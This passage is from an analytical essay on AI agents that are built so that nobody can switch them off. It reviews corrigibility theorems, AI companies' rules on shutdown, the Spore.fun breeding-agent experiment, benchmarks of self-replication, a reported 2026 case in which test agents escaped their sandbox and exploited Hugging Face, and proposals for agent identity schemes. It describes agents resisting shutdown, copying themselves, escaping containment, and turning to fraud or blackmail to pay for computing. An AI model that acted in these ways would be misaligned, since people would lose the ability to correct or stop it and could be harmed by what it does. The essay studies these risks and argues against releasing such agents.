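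It matters here for two reasons. First, an agent that reinvests in itself can do more harm each day than it did the day before. Suppose a faulty agent does 1 unit of harm on its first day, and the amount doubles every day. It will have done 7 units by the end of the third day and 1,023 by the end of the tenth, so stopping it a week earlier averts almost all of the harm. If it did 1 unit every day, stopping it a week earlier would avert 7 units.

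Second, a misaligned agent with an ordinary off-switch has to prevent its developers from shutting it down, perhaps by copying itself to another server, hiding what it is doing, or persuading someone not to act. Any of these attempts may fail or expose the agent. If a developer removes the switch in advance, the agent has no need to try, and people lose the warning that a failed attempt would have given them.

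Instrumental convergence could also be used to argue for removing the off-switch. If capable agents will evade their switches anyway, people are unlikely to use the switch in time, and removing it makes little difference. But such evasion is mostly a reason not to build these agents until people know how to keep control of them. The argument also applies only to agents that are very good at evading shutdown, and the switch is still worth having for any others.

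The strength of the tendency in practice is uncertain. The claim is about agents that pursue goals competently over time, and an agent that does one narrow task for an hour has little use for more servers. Language models have sometimes interfered with shutdown in tests, but it isn't clear why.

### What the theorems assume

Thornley proves three theorems about when an agent will interfere with its shutdown button, given various assumptions about its preferences. The first shows that an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. So the safest agent would not care whether the button is pressed, but the second theorem suggests that a useful agent usually will.

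Thornley's example is an agent whose job is to discover facts. Its run can be short or long, and it can discover between zero and five facts in either. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it has no preference between a short run with three facts and a long run with three, it must then prefer a long run with four facts to a short run with three. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most six of them. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to interfere with the button.

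The third theorem links patience to interference with shutdown. A reasonably patient agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, so it would also give up the 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101.

Thornley doubts that developers could be confident they had trained an agent to leave the button alone. An agent trained not to block the button might still build a decoy button, make threats, or get another agent to do the blocking. The problem could still be soluble, since the theorems' conclusions need not hold for an agent that violates one of their assumptions. One assumption is that, for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley was exploring whether training an agent to violate this assumption would keep it shutdownable.

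In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Nayebi first proves that no single reward can guarantee all five of the 2015 requirements in environments where an agent can tamper with its own reward and where some catastrophes earn a positive score. The proposed solution is to give the agent five separate scores, for:

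1. waiting for human approval
2. keeping the switch usable
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible effects
5. doing its task.

The weights on the scores are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for disobedience or deception. In a single round of a version of the off-switch game, such an agent's best strategy is always to wait for approval. Over many rounds, with copies that inherit the same scores, the chance that the agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible stays below a limit. This limit shrinks as the agent learns the scores more accurately, so much of the difficulty lies in measuring things like truthfulness well.

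Thornley and Nayebi both assume that someone can press the button. Without a button, the chance of a press is zero whatever the agent does, so the agent has no press to prevent or cause. Removing the button therefore settles the conflict over it in the agent's favour, though one could still count it as an advantage of unstoppable agents that they have less reason to deceive a developer who can't stop them.

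In Nayebi's game, a human answers "on" or "off" whenever the agent waits. If nobody could answer, an agent that put approval above everything else would wait forever. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can still do more harm than good on average. The proof that people benefit overall requires, among other things, a vigilant human who switches the agent off whenever they expect continuing to be worse than stopping.

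A developer might propose careful checking before release in place of a switch, but there are limits to what such checking can establish. Nayebi also shows that no algorithm can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the conditions for corrigibility. Such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, which is provably impossible for computers to solve in general. Checking a fixed number of steps is feasible, and proving that a particular simple program is safe may be too, so the result doesn't prevent a developer from sealing a short contract. But it rules out a test that a developer could run on any agent before releasing it to run indefinitely. Nayebi concludes that practical oversight has to restrict the kinds of agents people build, settle for probabilities, or rely on detecting problems and responding to them. People can do much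 less in response to a problem if nobody can stop the agent.

These results strengthen the objection. They show that even the willingness to stop is hard to guarantee, and the safety of an agent without a switch can't rest on that willingness anyway. It depends on whether the developer got the agent's goals right, or on limits the developer thought to build in.

### Whether "reverses" is the right word

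Corrigibility is about an agent's motives, and a model that is willing to be corrected doesn't become unwilling when it is sealed in hardware. A fixed smart contract has no motives, so it can neither accept nor resist correction, and calling it incorrigible is misleading. A contract that nobody can amend may well cause trouble, but of a kind familiar from badly drafted trusts.

The 2015 conditions require an agent to preserve its programmers' ability to correct it. They apply to the agent's behavior, so the agent does not violate them if its programmers give up that ability themselves. The claim that every unstoppable agent is the opposite of a corrigible one is therefore too strong.

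More accurately, removing the switch defeats the purpose of corrigibility. Researchers want agents to be willing to stop so that people can stop them. If people can't, the willingness is of little use. This version of the objection applies to sealed agents whatever their motives. It also applies to contracts, but carries little weight where a contract is simple enough to check and the sums are small.

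Some designs do reverse the aim of corrigibility research. A developer may give an agent the job of keeping itself running, by earning money for its computing and starting new copies when the owner of a machine shuts it down. This gives the agent much of the motivation that corrigibility researchers are trying to remove. If it starts copies that its developer cannot reach, it also violates the condition that any agent it builds must be corrigible too. OpenAI forbids its models to adopt self-preservation, evading shutdown or accumulating resources as goals in their own right, and lets them consider these only as a means of following legitimate instructions.

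### A willing model with nobody to defer to

If the model inside a sealed agent is willing to accept correction but nobody can correct it, the model could stop, carry on with its last instructions, or do whatever it thinks best.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec favours stopping over continuing without approval. Before a model works on its own, it and the user must agree on what it may do, what side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause to ask. This agreed scope must include a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the model must take no further action until someone confirms a new scope. Any agents it has delegated work to must also obey requests to stop. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* rules out the model doing what it thinks best, because benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and it does not want models to pursue that goal autonomously.

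Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude (2026) covers a related case, in which Claude has strong evidence that somebody has compromised its normal oversight, for example by stealing the model. The constitution says Claude should then withdraw its help and become passive, but should still not deceive people, copy itself elsewhere or resist being shut down. It does not treat the loss of legitimate oversight as permission for Claude to take charge of itself.

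Both companies' answer is roughly that a model with nobody to defer to should do less. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow its document. But even a model that followed it perfectly might not stop inside a sealed agent, because it may be unable to detect that it is in one. The model receives only the text that the surrounding program sends it. Each morning the program could send a new scope and a new timer in the developer's name, and the model could not detect that the developer wrote them a year ago and can no longer change them. It would keep following what appeared to be the developer's current instructions, even if the developer now urgently wanted it to stop.

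Letting the model read messages from the public would not solve this. Under OpenAI's rules, text that a model finds on a web page has no authority over it unless someone higher in the chain of command has granted it some. Without this rule, anyone could hijack an agent by posting instructions online. But if the sealed program gives outsiders no authority, the model should not treat their posts as orders to stop, even when the developer wrote them.

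## The reply that today's agents are too weak to matter

An AI agent that nobody can recall will do little damage if it isn't good at much. A builder can therefore agree that powerful AI systems should be corrigible and still see no need for corrigibility in a bot that posts jokes and trades cryptocurrency. On this view, a developer can easily satisfy the inequality for removing a switch, because the loss the switch would avert is so small that almost any benefit outweighs it.

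This reply has a lot of merit. The agents released so far mostly post on social media and trade tokens, and they often run out of money. They run on rented models and machines, so they stop when they can't pay. Many services also ask customers for identity documents or a phone number, which a program doesn't have. The failures are cheap too. If an agent loses a few thousand dollars to a trick, other developers learn about the trick, and it is better that they learn now than with an agent that manages a pension fund.

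Few people seem to defend the reply in print under their own names. Qu and colleagues answer two versions of it, that agents can't earn enough to support themselves and that they will be too rare to matter, but attribute neither to anyone. Allen and colleagues come close to it when they judge that AI and crypto are "still in the very early stages of meaningful integration", but they also list unstoppable agents among the dangers of combining the two, and want research into which of these dangers are realistic. One of the plainest statements of the reply is in a personal blog post by an AI agent, which runs on a server in somebody's house with electricity paid for by a human. *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026) concludes that the alarm about unstoppable agents "runs ahead of the evidence".

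### What happened at Spore.fun

The best-documented evidence comes from Spore.fun, the experiment with agents that breed. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala launched it on 25 December 2024 and called it a "Hunger Games for AI agents". Hu and Rong followed it for four months in *Spore in the Wild* (2025). They collected 17,214 posts by the first agent, traced the agents' transactions on the Solana blockchain, and interviewed core developers twice.

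Each agent was a program built around a language model and sealed in a TEE. Its life was supposed to go like this:

1. The agent creates its own login for X and launches a token of its own, a joke cryptocurrency.
2. It posts to attract buyers, and pays the rent on its computing from the money the token brings in.
3. If the token's total market value reaches $500,000, the program creates offspring with slightly altered settings, such as how often they post.
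4. If the token does not get there in a set time, such as 14 days, the agent destroys itself and its remaining money goes into a common fund.

The original agent had 13 descendants over four further generations. Dividing the size of each generation by that of the one before gives the average number of offspring per agent:

| Generation | Agents | Offspring per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
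| 3 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

A population of mortal agents lasts only if each leaves at least one successor on average. These agents did so for two generations, while speculators were buying almost any new token, but then averaged well below one. By 18 May 2025, all 13 descendants were dead and only the original agent was still running.

At that point the survivor's token had a market value of $1.1 million and its wallet held $114,072. Neither figure measures earnings. The market value is the token's price multiplied by the number of tokens, and an agent that tried to sell them all would drive the price down. The wallet balance is what the agent had left after expenses, and Hu and Rong do not break it down into income and costs. The agents also sold only their own tokens, so they showed that an agent can raise money from speculators in a boom, but not that it can support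 itself by selling goods or services.

The agents were also easy to exploit. Traders known as snipers, many of them bots, watched the wallets used to pay for new launches and bought the first tokens within the same block of transactions, before ordinary buyers could get any. This made a first generation of launches fail. Pranksters also discovered that the agents stored every reply they received, so anyone who repeated an insult often enough could get an agent to repeat it.

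The developers, not the agents, worked out how to deal with the snipers. Their first fix was a hasty patch that spread the money over seven launches and kept the one that snipers had touched least. A later version launched candidates in stages, abandoned any that attracted suspicious buying, and published an address only when the buyers looked genuine. The agents posted, made payments and reproduced from day to day without anyone approving each step, but people wrote the rules and repaired them when they failed. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), holders of a parent's token also voted on the character and purpose of its children.

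The developers of Spore.fun had a kill switch that could end any of its agents, so *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* is wrong to cite them as agents that no human can reach in and stop. X also had power over the agents. It limits each account to 2,400 posts a day, requires a verified phone number from accounts that use its developer tools, and in April 2025 introduced a policy that lets it suspend bots it considers manipulative.

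All this fits the reply well, but two details fit it less well. The first is that the developers programmed any agent to die if its token did poorly, so the extinctions are weak evidence about how long an agent would last if its developer had told it to keep going as long as it could pay.

The other concerns two agents of the second generation, Adam and Eve, which had identical code. After about two weeks of separate experience on X, a developer proposed letting the community help design their offspring. Adam posted that it wanted "no human-interaction features" in its children, and Eve welcomed the idea. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to chance and to the conversations each had stored, and warn against reading any intent into it. Even so, the agents' weakness did not make them predictable, since somebody who had carefully tested one before release would not have known what the other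 would say two weeks later.

### What an agent would need to support itself

Spore.fun's agents fell well short of what Qu and colleagues define as a self-sovereign agent. Such an agent can carry out tasks without real-time human oversight, and can acquire and spend enough resources to keep operating without a fixed sponsor. It can also move, copy or restart itself, so that no single party can easily shut it down, and can change its behavior, strategies or tools when conditions change. The definition sets no general standard of intelligence.

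They sort agents into four levels by how many of these properties each has. A Level 1 agent uses tools at a sponsor's expense. A Level 2 agent covers its own costs but still depends on one host. A Level 3 agent starts new copies faster than people take old ones down, and a Level 4 agent also revises its own methods and code to cope with pressure from platforms and markets. Spore.fun's survivor probably reached Level 2 at best, and only if its token brought in more than its computing cost. Qu and colleagues accept that no agent has reached Level 4. They also note that most such agents have a single source of income, usually a joke cryptocurrency, which one change in a platform's rules could end.

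Today's agents face several barriers, one of which is that they are bad at finishing paid work. On the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark made from real freelance projects such as animation and architectural design, leading agents succeeded at about 2.5% of projects. That was too low to rely on for income, although the field has moved fast since then and the score is now dated.

Another barrier is that hardly anybody measures whether an agent makes a profit, because benchmarks record successes but not costs. Two figures in the paper give a rough idea. One developer reported that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, or ten cents a post at most. The developer of a cheap model says it costs about a dollar an hour to run, which is $168 for a week of continuous use. An agent that earned that much at that running cost would have about $32 left for hosting,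 tools and mistakes. The figures come from different systems, and the first is one person's claim on LinkedIn, so they don't show that such an agent would cover its costs, but they suggest that breaking even wouldn't take an enormous improvement.

Reliability over long stretches of work is harder. An agent builds on its own earlier output, so a small early mistake can spoil everything after it. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never notices an error. Its chance of completing 100 steps correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and its chance of completing 1,000 is almost zero. If it gets 99.9% of steps right, it has a 90% chance of completing 100 steps and a 37% chance of completing 1,000. So a tenfold fall in the error rate lets it do jobs about ten times as long with the same reliability. This is why agents that do well on short jobs fail at long ones, and why they can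 quickly get better at long ones.

The last barrier is that agents are poor at improving themselves. A change to an agent's memory, instructions or strategy can break something that used to work, and there may be no one there to notice. Qu and colleagues think bigger models alone will not solve these problems.

They nevertheless reject the conclusion that agents will stay dependent on sponsors. An agent only needs to be profitable at one narrow task, or some of the time. Savings make this easier. At a dollar an hour, the $114,072 in the Spore.fun survivor's wallet would pay for 13 years of computing without further income, if the cryptocurrency held its value. At ten dollars an hour, it would last almost 16 months. An agent with a rich admirer, as Truth Terminal had, can keep running for a long time even if it is bad at its job.

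Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking steady revenue may find that spam or fraud pays better than legitimate work, even if its developer didn't intend this. An agent that can't produce an architectural drawing good enough for a client may still be able to send a million deceptive messages, and the scheme can succeed even if most of them fail. Low scores on professional work are therefore an unreliable guide to how much harm an agent can do.

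### Copying and long tasks

Researchers have also tested some of the necessary abilities directly. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan and colleagues instructed two openly available models to make a separate working copy of themselves on the computer they were running on. Meta's model succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. Both models are now long out of date. The result shows that copying itself was never the difficult part, but neither model had to find money, rent a machine or get past anyone trying to stop it.

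RepliBench (2025), a set of tests by Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, covered more of the steps an agent would need to replicate itself. Its 86 tasks, in 20 families, involve obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), setting up copies on new machines, and keeping them running. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the families, and in 9 of them on the hardest versions. This is a generous standard, because a model that succeeds only 7% of the time meets it if attempts are independent. The models had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last, and Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating on their own.

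The usual measure of how well AI systems handle long tasks comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates them. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues at METR timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks, then found the task length, measured by how long people took, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that length was about 50 minutes, and for the best models it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that pace, it would have reached six to seven hours by December 2026. The strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so progress has been at least that fast.

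These measurements count against the reply, but not decisively. A software task has a clear goal and usually a clear test of success, whereas an agent supporting itself must find customers, avoid thieves and decide what is worth doing. Still, what agents could do in early 2025 is poor evidence that they are weak now, because those models have been obsolete for some time.

### What changed in 2026

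The reply also relies on companies being able to cut agents off from good models. They can do this with a rented model, but not with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. An open-weight model may be weaker than the best closed ones, and an agent running a large one still has to pay somebody for expensive hardware.

Identity checks have gaps as well. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* points out that some services already run open-weight models for anyone who pays in cryptocurrency, without requiring an account. The checks also mainly hinder agents that have escaped. A developer who releases an agent deliberately can pass them on its behalf and then hand over the accounts, as TEE_HEE's developers did with their agent's email and X accounts. The checks would be a problem for the agent only if it lost those accounts and had to open new ones.

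The clearest evidence that AI agents are no longer harmless came from AI companies. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in an internal test of hacking ability had escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and exploited a vulnerability at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Jung, Avin and Strait (2026), in *AI agents could break the open web*, treat the incident as a sign that safeguards are falling behind the agents that companies deploy. Hermes lists similar disclosures that summer by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

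Nobody had built these agents to be unstoppable, and Hermes describes the incidents as narrow. The agents were also taking part in hacking tests, so they had been set to attack something. But the OpenAI incident does refute the idea that today's agents couldn't do serious harm if nobody could stop them, because it showed that an agent can break into a well-known technology company. Once an open-weight model has comparable abilities, developers of unstoppable agents will be able to use it.

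In the autumn of 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, published *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*, by Ben Hayum, Janet Egan and Caleb Withers. (Hu and Rong's 2026 paper on who can end an agent has the same main title.) Hermes quotes the Center's report as saying, "If sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon." Euronews' *'Sovereign AI agents' could evade every kill switch and threaten national security* (2026) summarizes the report as arguing that the next big risk comes from agents that never stop, rather than ones that go rogue on a particular task.

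According to Hermes, the report calls an agent "persistent" if it operates outside human control but has a fixed goal that it could finish, and "sovereign" if it pursues its own survival indefinitely. The summer's incidents involved persistent agents. Minimal sovereignty requires that an agent can keep its own model and computing running and change its own directives. In the expanded form, it can also acquire resources, multiply, coordinate with other agents, resist shutdown and improve itself.

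Qu and colleagues use a different definition. They deliberately restrict their analysis to agents that keep the top-level goal their developer gave them, such as making money or staying in operation, and revise only their methods. So an agent could be self-sovereign in their sense without being even minimally sovereign in the think tank's. But an agent that pursues a bad fixed goal for years is enough to worry about, and the objection from corrigibility doesn't depend on agents choosing new goals.

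The quotation is weak evidence about timing, because it comes second-hand from a blog written by an AI and gives no date more specific than "soon". But Qu and colleagues independently call self-sovereign agents a "near-term possibility", after listing every barrier above. As far as published work goes, the people who have looked most closely at these agents' weaknesses don't expect those weaknesses to last.

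### How long an agent stays weak

The reply is mostly right about the agents that people have deliberately released so far. Spore.fun's agents cost some speculators money and annoyed some people on X, and the lack of a usable off-switch would have added little to that harm. But releasing an agent to run indefinitely is a decision about all the years it might run, and the failures so far are evidence about only the first of those years.

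The number of years depends on how fast such agents fail. Suppose developers release 1,000 agents, and each has a 10% chance of failing in any month because it runs out of money or loses its host. After five years, about two will be left. If the chance is 1% a month, about 547 will be left. An agent can lower its chance of failing by having large savings and low costs, without becoming smarter.

Even in the first case, the two survivors will tend to be the agents that were cheapest to run, had the most money, or were best at finding more of it, so we can infer little about them from the average agent's incompetence. The same problem affects the claim that rare agents don't matter. Qu and colleagues compare them to early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers), which looked like a fringe nuisance at first but had lasting effects. The survivors would also have access to better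 free models and cheaper computing than existed when they were built, and some might be designed to switch to those models as they appear.

The argument about low-stakes lessons has a similar limit. Spore.fun's developers learned from the snipers, and the next generation had better defences because somebody could still change the code. If nobody can change an agent, developers can still learn from its failures how to build the next one, but the failed agent will go on making the same mistake.

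A developer who really is relying on an agent's weakness could have the agent shut itself down on a fixed date, while it is still likely to be weak. Nobody would hold a switch, so neither a thief nor a censor could misuse one, and Spore.fun's two-week rule shows that developers can build in a shutdown. The date would have to be stored where the agent couldn't alter it. A developer who refuses any such limit needs some reason other than the agent's weakness today to think it will be safe in ten years.

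## The reply that such agents are coming whatever anyone decides

A developer might answer that restraint is pointless, because somebody else will release such an agent, or one will escape. Dean Ball's essay *On the Loose* (2026), published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, makes the fullest case that such agents are coming. Ball used to advise the White House on AI policy and now heads strategic futures at OpenAI. He does not build unstoppable agents and dislikes the idea of releasing them on purpose. But if he is right that they are inevitable, it is less clear what anyone would gain by refusing to build them.

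### Why Ball thinks they are inevitable

Ball starts from the agents that broke into Hugging Face. They had gone rogue, but their weights stayed on OpenAI's hardware, so somebody could have walked up to the machines and pulled the plug. He expects later agents to be self-sovereign in roughly Qu and colleagues' sense, with weights in many places and money to pay their own bills. His reasons are these:

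1. Companies want many of the necessary abilities for commercial reasons, and others come with making models more intelligent and better at long tasks.
2. Instrumental convergence may lead agents with long-term objectives to protect their money, computing and copies, even if they aren't conscious.
3. Alignment is unsolved, and nobody can impose the partial solutions on every AI company in the world.
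4. There are several ways out. An agent may escape during training or testing, or break free after a company has deployed it, or somebody may release it deliberately.

Ball says he has met people, some of them "quite well-resourced", who intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents. Some see it as performance art, while others are convinced that computation is only mathematics and so can never be unsafe. He names none of them, so it is hard to know how many there are or whether they will go through with it. He thinks people may one day consider such releases "crimes, or at least grave sins".

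Ball does not expect every self-sovereign agent to be rogue. All of them will have to pay for computing, which he regards as the only technological limit on their spread. They could do freelance work, but he expects competition between agents to push the pay down to subsistence, and crime may pay better. For example, an agent that reads a million words in seconds could search public and stolen data for evidence of people's affairs and use it against them. Ball is very unsure how many agents would choose crime, because that depends on their incentives, and therefore on the law.

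### The argument from prohibition

This is why Ball opposes a complete ban. An agent barred from lawful work would still have to pay for its computing, so a ban would push it towards crime, much as the War on Drugs made the drug trade worse.

Whether a ban would backfire depends on how many agents it prevents. Suppose that without one there would be 1,000 self-sovereign agents, 200 of them criminal. The ban prevents a fraction d of all of them from ever running. Of the remaining agents that would have been lawful, a fraction s turn to crime and the rest run out of money. The number of criminal agents is then

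(1 − d) × (200 + 800 × s)

If the ban prevents half of the agents, crime increases only if more than a quarter of the remaining lawful ones turn to crime. If it prevents four fifths, crime can't increase even if all the remaining lawful ones do. This assumes that the ban deters everyone equally, which favours the ban. If it deters only people who would have released lawful agents, the 200 criminal ones remain, and any lawful agents that turn to crime add to them.

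The drug analogy fits a ban on doing business with ownerless agents better than a ban on releasing them. A ban on business affects agents that already exist and could drive them underground, as Ball fears. A ban on release applies to people, before there is an agent that could be driven underground. A government could punish release and still allow agents that exist despite the ban to do legal business.

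The two policies conflict somewhat, because people have more reason to release an agent if it can register and trade no matter where it came from. The authorities could admit the agent and prosecute whoever released it, if they can find that person.

### How an identity scheme would work

Ball would give every agent a permanent identifier, like an American's Social Security number. Human users would need one too, although he wants people to remain free to speak anonymously online. Anyone dealing with an agent should be able to see whether it works for a person, so that the person can answer for negligence or malice. An agent that belongs to nobody would have its own identifier and could trade as long as it obeyed the law. If it committed crimes, it would be blacklisted from the legitimate economy, and the authorities would freeze its assets.

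Ball would limit what even law-abiding ownerless agents could do in the physical world. He does not want them to buy up the houses on his block and bulldoze them. He suggests restricting their purchases of real estate, and letting an agent operate construction equipment only if a human is responsible for what it does.

Ball leaves open whether an identifier should cover a single running agent or a whole model family. If it covers a single agent, a criminal agent could start a copy of itself and register the copy as a newcomer. If it covers a family, one agent's crime could put every self-sovereign agent built on the same model on the blacklist. Ball likes the incentive that family-wide blacklisting would give the AI systems that will soon do much of the research at AI companies, since they would want their successors to behave. But if thousands of agents share a model, one of them is almost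 bound to commit a crime, and the rest gain little by staying honest. Ball accepts that the threshold for blacklisting a family would have to be much higher than one crime.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe in more detail how identifiers could work for agents that have someone behind them. Their proposal came out of a workshop of twenty-five people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. An agent registers with a third party, which records the responsible person or company and issues a pseudonym. Like a licence plate, the pseudonym means little on its own. A shop could ignore it for a small purchase, while a bank could ask the registry what the agent has permission to do before making a large transfer. If the agent causes harm, the victim can find out who is responsible through legal process. The registry would also need to track an agent's ancestry, because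 agents can split, merge and copy themselves.

This design excludes ownerless agents, because every pseudonym is linked to a legal person. The same seems true of "proof of control", a standard that the Advanced AI Society is developing. The society's members include several prominent figures from the blockchain industry. Roberts (2026), in *The AI industry 'hates crypto people'*, explains that agents would have to prove, partly through distributed ledgers, that their actions were authorized. An agent with nobody to authorize it presumably could not do this. Similar technology could therefore be used either to admit ownerless agents, as Ball wants, or to exclude them.

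Neither version is close to working. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), a draft internet standard, states that no existing standard gives agents a persistent, verifiable identity anchored in hardware. Without such an identity, one operator can pose as thousands of separate agents, and a blacklist does little to stop an agent that can return under a new name.

### An off-switch in other hands

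Some parts of Ball's scheme could halt an agent against its will, which would make them an off-switch:

| Measure | Effect on a criminal agent | Could it halt the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Helps people work out which agent did what | No |
| Limits on property and equipment | Reduce the harm it can do | No |
| Freezing its assets | Leaves it less money for computing | Only if it can't earn more |
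| Blacklisting by customers | Cuts off its lawful income | Slowly, and only if crime doesn't pay its bills |
| Blacklisting by owners of computers | Leaves it nowhere to run | Yes, if all of them take part |

The financial measures are slow. If an agent has $20,000 and spends $24 a day on computing, freezing 90% of its money leaves it enough for 83 days. If it can make $24 a day from fraud, it never has to stop. The last measure is much stronger, and Ball supports part of it, since he thinks nobody should be able to rent large amounts of cloud computing anonymously.

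Hadfield and colleagues warn that strict limits on ordinary payments could drive agents to cryptocurrency, which would suit a rogue agent well, partly because it lacks identity checks. They suggest that AI companies train models to refuse to deal in cryptocurrency without a human's permission. That might restrain an agent that escapes from one of those companies, but it would do little to stop a builder who takes an open-weight model and trains the refusal out of it.

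So Ball's plan for living with self-sovereign agents relies on somebody being able to cut off the bad ones, and to that extent he agrees with the objection from corrigibility. He would divide that power among registries, banks and cloud companies instead of leaving it with the developer. Builders who fear censorship would object to this too, since a government might control the blacklist. Ball is unsure who should run the system, and expects Americans to distrust one led by the federal government.

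A blacklist is also a poor substitute for correction. One reader commented beneath the essay that identity infrastructure establishes who is accountable for a decision but not whether the decision was right. If an agent has slightly wrong goals but breaks no law, nothing in the scheme would correct them.

### Legal standing for agents that nobody owns

Other writers have also looked for ways to fit ownerless agents into the legal system. RNWY, a company that sells agent registration, quotes Google DeepMind on an agent that pays its own server costs and outlives its creator. If the agent does harm, there is no responsible person to hold liable. DeepMind suggests borrowing from maritime law, under which a claimant can sue a ship itself. But a court can seize a ship in port, and it can do the equivalent to an agent only if the agent keeps money or computing resources within the court's reach.

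Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes three tiers of registration for agents. The basic tier would give an agent an identifier, the second would give it legal protections as an incentive to register, and the top tier would require a bond locked in a smart contract. Victims could claim the bond even if nobody could find the agent's other assets. But registration is voluntary, and an agent that plans to commit fraud has little reason to register.

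*Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further. It describes granting misaligned AI systems the autonomy they ask for instead of keeping them under control, and eventually giving them many of the rights of adult humans, including self-ownership and the right to make contracts. Self-ownership would be hard to combine with an off-switch that someone else could use at will, though a legal system could still let courts order an AI to be halted, as it lets them imprison people.

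Most actual legislation is more cautious. Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina's Congress is considering a bill for companies that AI agents would run but humans would own, and that Delaware has a similar proposal. They also point out a danger in all of these ideas. If an agent can be liable in its own name, the people behind it may use it to escape liability.

### What inevitability leaves open

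Ball's prediction that some self-sovereign agents will exist is plausible, but we can infer very little from it about how many there will be. If 1,000 groups could each release one, and each had a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, at least one release that year would be practically certain, and the expected number would be ten. If laws and social pressure cut each group's chance to 0.1%, the chance of at least one release over five years would still be above 99%, but the expected number over those years would fall from fifty to five. When Ball writes that no regulation "will solve the problem", he may be right in the sense that no regulation would bring the number to zero, just as laws against burglary don't eliminate burglary. He himself says that the number could be small or unimaginably large, and that how agents behave depends partly on laws and institutions.

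The number of agents released might matter less if they can multiply. Ball compares them to a new species entering an ecosystem, and once a species has established itself, the number of individuals that arrived hardly matters. But the number could still affect whether any population gets established, because most arrivals may die out first, as Spore.fun's lineages did. If each agent that gets loose has a 2% chance of founding a lasting population, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of five will. If a public toolkit lets people release 1,000, at least one almost certainly will.

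A few escaped agents would also be easier to deal with than agents released on purpose from a toolkit. The company that lost them would know the model, have records of what it had done and have good reason to help catch it. People who release agents from a toolkit can prepare them for pursuit, and each time one is taken down, the toolkit's users learn how to make the next one harder to stop. But an agent that escaped from a leading laboratory might be far more capable than anything in the toolkit, and could do more damage alone than a thousand weaker ones.

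When such agents arrive is also undecided, and by Ball's own account the timing matters a great deal. He believes that governing AI may depend on an identity system that nobody has seriously begun to build, and that people could lose control if they don't act. A developer who releases an unstoppable agent now does so before that system exists. Waiting five years might not prevent such agents from eventually appearing, but it could make them much less dangerous when they do.

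The angriest response to the essay came from another reader, who called it outrageous that people who work at AI companies describe the danger as inevitable, as though they could stop only if someone else made them. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) similarly criticizes technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Ball is open to this charge because he works for the company whose agents broke into Hugging Face and writes that there was "probably nothing we could have ever done" to prevent self-sovereign AI.

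His best answer is that predicting something is different from approving of it. He says the arrival of these agents may not be good, condemns people who would release them on purpose, and apologizes for not having warned the public sooner. If they are coming, denying it only wastes time that people could spend preparing. He also doesn't think everything about AI is inevitable. In an October 2026 lecture at Harvard, he attacked the assumption that machines will take over from people in running society and said, "I detest the sense of inevitability," according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He argued that someone who had heard today's AI described five or ten years ago would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. The same caution applies to self-sovereign agents, because knowing that a model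 could support itself isn't enough to predict how soon many will.

This answer defends Ball better than it defends a builder. Someone who releases an agent adds to the number of such agents and is responsible for what that agent does, even if others would have released theirs anyway. A builder could reply that there is only so much work for such agents, so a well-behaved one would take business from worse ones. That might be true in a crowded market, but the builder would need to be confident that the agent will stay well behaved for as long as it runs. According to the objection from corrigibility, nobody yet knows how to be confident of that.

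## Can an agent described as unstoppable be stopped in practice?

The objection from corrigibility and the builders' promise both depend on the agent having no working off-switch. If somebody can still halt an "unstoppable" agent, people have less to fear from it, but a dissident who relies on it is less safe than the builder claims.

Hu and Rong analyse the question in terms of "infrastructural hardness", the degree to which the systems an agent runs on resist collapse or intervention by a single party. They divide those systems into six layers: cables and data centres, the internet's routing, the blockchain, the protocol for renting machines, the sealed hardware, and the agent itself with its model, memory and keys. An agent is harder to stop if its computing is spread over many machines, if it alone holds its keys, if nobody can change its code, and if it has enough money to switch providers.

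Hardness can differ between parts of an agent. Freysa, for example, controlled a pool of prize money, and people competed to talk it into paying out. Nobody could override its refusals, so Hu and Rong consider it sovereign over the prize but not in general. They rate Truth Terminal lower than a fully sealed agent because X could suspend its account. They put Spore.fun near the hard end of the scale and write that its developers could not terminate the agents, but the experiment had a kill switch.

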